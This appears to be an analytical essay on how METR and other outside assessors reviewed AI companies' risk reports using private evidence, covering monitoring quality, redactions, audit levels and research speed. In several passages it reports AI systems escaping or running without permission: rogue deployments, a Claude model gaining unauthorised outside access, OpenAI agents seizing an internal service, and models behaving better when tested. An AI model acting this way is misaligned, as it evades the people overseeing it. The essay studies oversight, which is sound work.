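The first claim METR reviewed was about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, including the models poisoning the training data of future models or escaping to run independently. Their case rested largely on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

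METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critique by its own stress-testing team, unredacted samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. It then asked further questions, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

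METR agreed with the conclusion. It accepted the first of the three claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason harmfully "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought such reasoning was unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

The redactions in the public version were small, and METR found them justified on balance. Only two affected its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. After reading the redacted details, METR accepted that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1. An outsider could not have confirmed this, so the private evidence slightly lowered concern.

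METR's review also improved Anthropic's public report. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues with the report, six of them significant. Anthropic fixed many of these before the review was published. The published version lists 12 issues, some of them new and three of them significant.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The private evidence METR saw included five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

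METR again agreed, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual, which would make the results of Anthropic's alignment tests look more reassuring than they should. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

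Public evidence helped settle the matter. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Reviewers can't draw on such evidence for a model that stays inside the company, as Model 2 has. The evidence was also a little weaker than it looked. A Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August. That model may not have been Opus 4.6, but the case shows that a reviewer with private access can be as unaware of an incident as the public if the company hasn't discovered it.

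### Agreement without adequate evidence

In its first full risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic also argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research and development (R&D) in any field. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, Anthropic supplied additional private material, and METR reused some of the private material from its March review.

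METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its argument, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had based its argument partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would change the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points.

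METR also raised a more basic objection. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up research before then, which could also be dangerous. By the autumn, the main question was about this earlier speedup.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating R&D in any of them. By METR's standard, outsiders who accepted Anthropic's conclusion were right about the risk, but METR's agreement did not mean that Anthropic had proved its case. The review does not clearly show that the private material changed METR's view in either direction.

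### Four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, is the only one of these reviews to look beyond Anthropic. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly they thought AI was progressing.

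METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents working on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three needed to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

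This finding is compatible with Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" rating from the same period, because an agent could start a small rogue deployment without coming close to causing a catastrophe. But someone who had read only that the risk was very low might have been surprised to learn that agents could plausibly run without permission.

Events that summer fit METR's conclusion fairly well. OpenAI's agents took control of an internal service and exchanged messages for weeks before the company understood what was happening. The fit isn't exact, because OpenAI had launched those agents itself for a test. But a reviewer with private access had warned in general terms of something like this when most outsiders had no particular reason to expect it.

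The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the final report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learned about the companies as a group but not about the weakest one, which could matter more because carelessness at one company is enough to allow a theft or let a model misbehave.

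The right to leave silently could also make the companies' monitoring look better than it was. Suppose five companies had started the exercise, with monitoring that deserved scores of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 20. If the lowest-scoring company had left, the average would have risen from 56 to 65, and readers would have thought that only four companies had ever taken part. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers would not be able to tell if it had.

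### A low rating that depends on weak models

Anthropic raised its ratings for two of the four kinds of risk in its August 2026 report, neither above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One was misalignment in high-stakes settings, which rose from "very low" to "low". The other was help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic re-rated after finding a gap in its filters. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before.

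The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument on misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without detection. Another is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Several more concern how likely monitoring and other safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. These are different reasons for the same low risk rating, so a reviewer could accept some and doubt others.

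Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the risk from misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

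The distinction affects how long the reassurance will last. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of harbouring harmful aims, safeguards that would fail half the time, and only a 0.1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. A second company's model has a 10% chance of being capable enough, but its safeguards would fail only 0.5% of the time, which also gives 1 in 10,000. If the first company's next model is as capable as the second company's and nothing else changes, its risk rises to 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but METR's description of Anthropic resembles the first company more than the second. An outsider who read "low" and credited the safeguards would have the right estimate for July and would be too calm about the following year.

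The same review contains the clearest case of private evidence making a safeguard look worse. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who trusted the public description would have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security rather than to avoid embarrassment, since an account of what a monitor misses could help a person, or a future model, get past it. But even a company that redacts only for security would tend to hide its monitoring failures, making the public version look better than the full one. In the October 2025 review, by contrast, the redacted material concerned how Anthropic had built its models, and reading it left METR slightly more comfortable.

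Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than METR had in some other reviews. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could tell that the public version left out examples, but they had no way to know what the internal version might have left out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 5 November, METR published two documents about the speed of AI research at Anthropic. One reviewed the August report's section on automated R&D. Anthropic had publicly written that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Benzinga, 2026).

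*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

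The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader who knew only that research was "significantly" faster and less than twice as fast might have guessed 1.5. At that rate, a year of work would produce as much progress as 18 months at the old pace, compared with nearly 24 months at 1.97. The reader could not tell from the sentence that the company's estimate was at the top of the range it had described.

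Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which counts in its favour. If the true figure was 1.7, for example, then "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary. But the public version left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below 2.

Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR reviewed the private report and a great deal of other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold by then. On this question, the private evidence clearly raised concern about how close a danger might be, but not about the danger from the models Anthropic already had.

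### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

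METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Brinsa points out that one useful item was the date each model became available to most employees. With these dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones and track progress beyond the latest release.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made almost two years of progress at the old rate in a single year.

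The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied the assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster.

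METR based its overall judgment on private evidence as well as the scores. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The judgment applied to well-specified tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it is unclear how far the judgment extends to messier work.

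METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration, and was confident that it wasn't faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so even complete access would not have produced a firm answer.

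In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days still has to wait for the computers to run it. The gap between 12 and 2 is a reason to be cautious about using insiders' impressions to measure how quickly AI is advancing.

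### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

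Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it (quoted by Brinsa). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Gan's model of racing labs supports this concern to some extent, because findings that rivals can use may change how fast all the labs move.

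The missing evidence might not have made the conclusion clearer. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert might have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5 from the same material.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is perhaps the worst omission, because a legislator deciding how urgently to act needs to know whether the acceleration will continue and can see only METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

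News reports left out more of the detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a reasonable headline finding, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3, so a reader would think METR was much surer than it was.

### Whether outsiders could have known already

Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a calmer view, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that view hard to maintain. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

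Whether progress jumped once or sped up permanently matters more than the small difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Suppose the jump was worth six months of progress. After two years, a company that jumped once and then returned to its old pace would have made the equivalent of 30 months of progress at that pace, while a company that permanently doubled its speed would have made 48. The unreleased models mattered mainly because they helped show which of these was happening.

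Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Many readers concluded that powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Even people who follow the subject for a living had underestimated the pace, so the wider public probably had too.

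Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly. He pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, and that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in another system card six weeks earlier. By his account, outsiders had been warned but discounted the warning. That may well have been reasonable, because an AI company gains from telling investors that its technology is improving quickly. METR's access helped by letting someone without that financial incentive check the claim.

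An outsider could also have got a high number from public figures. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. He calculated that if the code was as good as before, AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa works at METR but gave this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed. His number happens to resemble METR's later one, but he was estimating output per researcher rather than the rate at which models improve.

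### Relying on METR

Every review discussed here comes from METR, so a bias at METR would affect all of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, where auditors would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

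These ties could make METR too gentle, but its record gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, that its monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. But METR has also admitted leaving a few unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report, and outsiders can't know how much harsher a more distant reviewer would have been. People who choose to work on AI risk may also lean towards alarm, which would bias the reviews the other way. A second reviewer with the same access but different ties would help to settle this.

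Anthropic's power over publication is a separate problem. It could have vetoed the 20 October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto can affect a series of reviews even if the company rarely uses it. If a reviewer disagrees with a company in two of ten reviews and the company blocks those two, the public sees eight reviews that all agree with the company. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to METR's unbroken agreement with Anthropic's overall ratings than to the criticisms that Anthropic allowed it to publish. For the 5 November assessments, METR described a right to redact non-public information. By then, Anthropic had also committed to giving outside evaluators such as METR more lasting access.

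The companies are not a representative sample either. Only Anthropic appears in this series of reviews, and only three others joined the exercise in the spring. Under disclosure theory, companies that invite a reviewer probably expect a fairly favorable review. If private evidence made even Anthropic's monitoring look worse, it might have the same or a larger effect at a company that has never had an outside review. But nobody has made that comparison, and some companies may not take part because they lack the staff to support a review.

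### The direction of each update

METR never rejected a company's overall rating of the risk. On narrower questions, private evidence raised concern in three of the seven documents and slightly lowered it in one. In the other three, it had no clear effect or there was no public judgment to compare it with. Outsiders therefore seem to have worried too little about the quality of Anthropic's monitoring and the speed of its research, though the company's risk ratings of "low" or "very low" held up by METR's standard.

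Seven documents are too few to establish a pattern. If private evidence were equally likely to raise or lower concern, concern would still rise in at least three of the four clear cases about 31% of the time. The last two documents also came out of the same eleven weeks, so they are closer to one observation than two.

All three increases came in October and November 2026. By then the models were more capable, METR had more experience, and for the last two documents it had far more access than in earlier reviews. Any of these could explain why it became more concerned. The earlier reviews may have been too reassuring if the reason was greater access, but if it was more capable models, they may have been right when METR wrote them and since gone out of date.

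| Review | Company's public position | METR's verdict | Effect of private evidence on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk | Agreed | Slightly lower, for Opus 4.1 |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed, partly because of public use without major incidents | No clear effect |
| Spring 2026, rogue deployments at four companies | No shared public estimate | Small ones plausible, highly robust ones not | No public judgment to compare |
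| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low risk | Agreed, but found the company's evidence inadequate | No clear effect |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Low risk | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited | Higher, about monitoring |
| 5 November 2026, automated R&D | Low risk, and research not yet twice as fast | Agreed on risk, but warning threshold plausibly crossed | Higher, about speed |
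| 5 November 2026, speed of research | Not yet twice as fast, as of August | About twice as fast by October, with wide uncertainty | Higher, about speed |

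## Ways to check safety claims without publishing secrets

An AI company might claim that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging the company's research. The best evidence would be a record of which attacks the monitoring caught and which it missed, but publishing the misses would show an attacker, or a future model, what to try. If the company keeps the record private, outsiders have only its claim, which a careless company could make just as easily.

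Outsiders need a check that companies with poor safeguards would often fail. Suppose half of all companies have good monitoring, and all of them claim to. An outsider learns nothing from the claim alone. If an auditor passes 90% of the companies with good monitoring and 30% of the others, a pass raises the chance that a company's monitoring is good from 50% to 75%. If the auditor passes only 5% of the others, the chance rises to about 95%. An outsider can learn this much without seeing the evidence, but has to know how strict the auditor is.

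Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to its safety work. Instead, it lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

### Auditors and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 contributors published in January 2026, is a detailed plan for such checks. An auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

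An auditor would examine the whole company instead of a single model. For example, an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would probably have missed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

Some audits take much more on trust than others, so *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
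|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all developers of advanced models |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
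| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. They might interview staff and study a model's internals and training, the company's records of safety decisions, and how it divides its computing power. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive documents to a few auditors on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that it can't hand over, but then everyone would have to trust the summary. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion relied on a model for much of their reading and caught it making errors.

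At AAL-1, the auditor depends so much on the company's own information that a dishonest company could pass. An outsider who hears that a company passed an audit therefore needs to know the audit's level.

An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Under this rule, that finding would lapse once Anthropic began using a much more capable model.

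Outsiders can't easily judge how strict an auditor is, so the plan includes a body to accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The plan models this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test AI models. All three organisations have since become assessors at AI companies and would gain from growing demand for audits, though this doesn't make the argument for audits wrong.

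### When paperwork replaces safety

*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". An auditor who checks only whether a company has a monitoring policy might pass 90% of the companies with good monitoring and 80% of the others. In the earlier example, a pass would then raise the chance of good monitoring only from 50% to 53%, so the audit would cost money and reassure people while giving them almost no new information.

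Auditors can test safeguards instead of reading about them, so that a company can't pass by writing a better document. Anthropic had a policy of filtering requests about biological weapons, but an auditor who asked for the filter's logs from every platform would have discovered that some platforms had none. Charnock and colleagues describe a real test of this sort, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

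Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to concentrate on verification because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either, so an auditor could confirm every claim and still leave the largest risks unexamined.

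Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, proposing explanations, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and tell a tough investigator from a friendly one, which is hard when the public sees only a verdict.

Published evidence would also help companies copy each other's safety work. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn mainly from public documents, such as system cards and risk reports. Cotra says that these generally lack the detail that would make them most helpful. Secrecy about safeguards can therefore make rival companies less safe and leave the public less informed.

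This approach works only for evidence that a company lets investigators publish. METR came close to Cotra's standard in its work on the Hugging Face intrusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Evidence is more useful to readers than an auditor's opinion of it, but when the evidence has to stay secret, a strict auditor's opinion is still much better than the company's word.

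### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A company may have used the model internally for a long time by then, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But testing only the finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

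In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

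| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and special rules cover what employees say |
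| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and records of its behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

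The METR team at Anthropic has company equipment and workspace. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not done what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to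 employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has also said that no standards exist. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

An assessor's findings depend heavily on who chooses the evidence. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 test records show a model misbehaving. An assessor who picks 100 records at random has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the company picks the 100, the chance could be zero. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines at OpenAI, which makes it harder for OpenAI to choose flattering evidence, though the two had to agree on which run METR would examine and what access it would have.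 Transluce can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about the gaps.

Access is also of limited use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important too.

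### Redaction, delay and the old veto

Anthropic could have blocked the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Its October terms, which allow redactions but not a veto, are a real improvement because a veto can hide a whole assessment, while readers can usually see where text has been redacted.

The value of the new terms depends on how Anthropic uses its right to redact. Anthropic describes that right as narrow, but METR wrote that, for the assessments of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded assessor sees.

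OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Readers might then see a serious criticism with little support, which OpenAI could dispute more easily than if the evidence were public. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

The rules about conversations with employees are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during part of a training run. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent evidence, such as logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

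A reasonable argument for this is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But warnings from staff were among the most revealing facts to emerge after the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI didn't publish them. According to NPR, if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This may well deter employees with complaints about management from approaching Apollo.

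Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released models, so its published results will leave out the models that outsiders know least about. It will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access to that committee. The committee may act on a problem with an internal model, but the public would have no way to know about the problem or the response.

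OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but a finding can become useless if the company replaces the model before the warning comes out. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed a week after finishing work there, which suggests that even a sensitive report doesn't have to take months. Nobody can yet judge the delays at OpenAI in practice, because Transluce's six weeks there were due to begin only in early December.

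### Payment and goodwill

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies give it access to models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose more than one client if a report frightened them.

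If companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, no single company could punish a harsh report by refusing to rehire the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends exploring arrangements like this. It also calls for standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors.

Even if someone else paid, an organisation that studies the most advanced models would still depend on the goodwill of the companies that make them, because it needs access to the models. Losing that access can do it more damage than losing funding. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises. It says it does this to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible concerns, but a company could misuse the same power to keep out a difficult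 critic.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tied their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Breaking that pledge would at least embarrass them. But in the earlier example, the auditor's strictness mattered because every company had to be audited. If participation is voluntary, the companies most likely to fail can stay out.

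### What a redaction statement adds

A blacked-out passage in a report might hide a company's computing budget or a failed safety test. A redaction statement helps readers tell whether the missing text matters. In it, a reviewer who has seen both the full and redacted versions says whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions.

METR attaches statements about redactions to its reviews. For its spring report on four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. For its November review of automated research, it stated that it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Anthropic had agreed to such statements in advance. Without this agreement, a company with the right to redact could conceivably remove the statement too.

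If the reviewer is honest, the statement rules out the worst possibility, that the company quietly removed evidence that would have reversed the conclusion. Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgment of what is important. METR might consider a detail about computing power unimportant to a conclusion about current risk, while a forecaster would find it the most useful fact in the document. The statement also can't cover evidence the company never showed the reviewer, or incidents the company hasn't discovered.

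Other assessors are adopting the practice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Transluce can also disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions in a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum.

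These statements would be more informative if more reviewers made them, for the same reason as in Grossman's example of unlabelled boxes of apples. If every reviewer who can give a clean statement does so, readers should be suspicious of a review without one. But this works only if readers know that the reviewer was free to make a statement. Transluce published its terms on 13 November, before its work began, so readers of its eventual report will know what Transluce was allowed to tell them.

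### Disclosure about internal models

Assessors see a company for a few weeks or months, and most companies have no assessors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish basic facts about the models they use in-house. The proposal covers any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code or testing other models, so a public chatbot would count if the company also let it change the training process for its successor.

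The proposal has four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, how the internal models relate to public ones, and the share of internal computing they use |
| Usage | The kinds of task they do, how long they work without human direction, and the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
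| Safeguards | The types of monitoring in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and results from tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, what behaviour staff look for, and how they respond to it |

Several of these would fill gaps that now mislead outsiders. Benchmark scores would have corrected the belief that Anthropic had no model better than the ones it sold. Knowing whether models typically work alone for minutes or for days would help outsiders estimate how far an incident could go before anyone noticed.

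Companies already disclose a few such facts. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Charnock and colleagues propose a framework for making these disclosures systematic, with new benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies could use the same framework for the confidential reports that new laws require.

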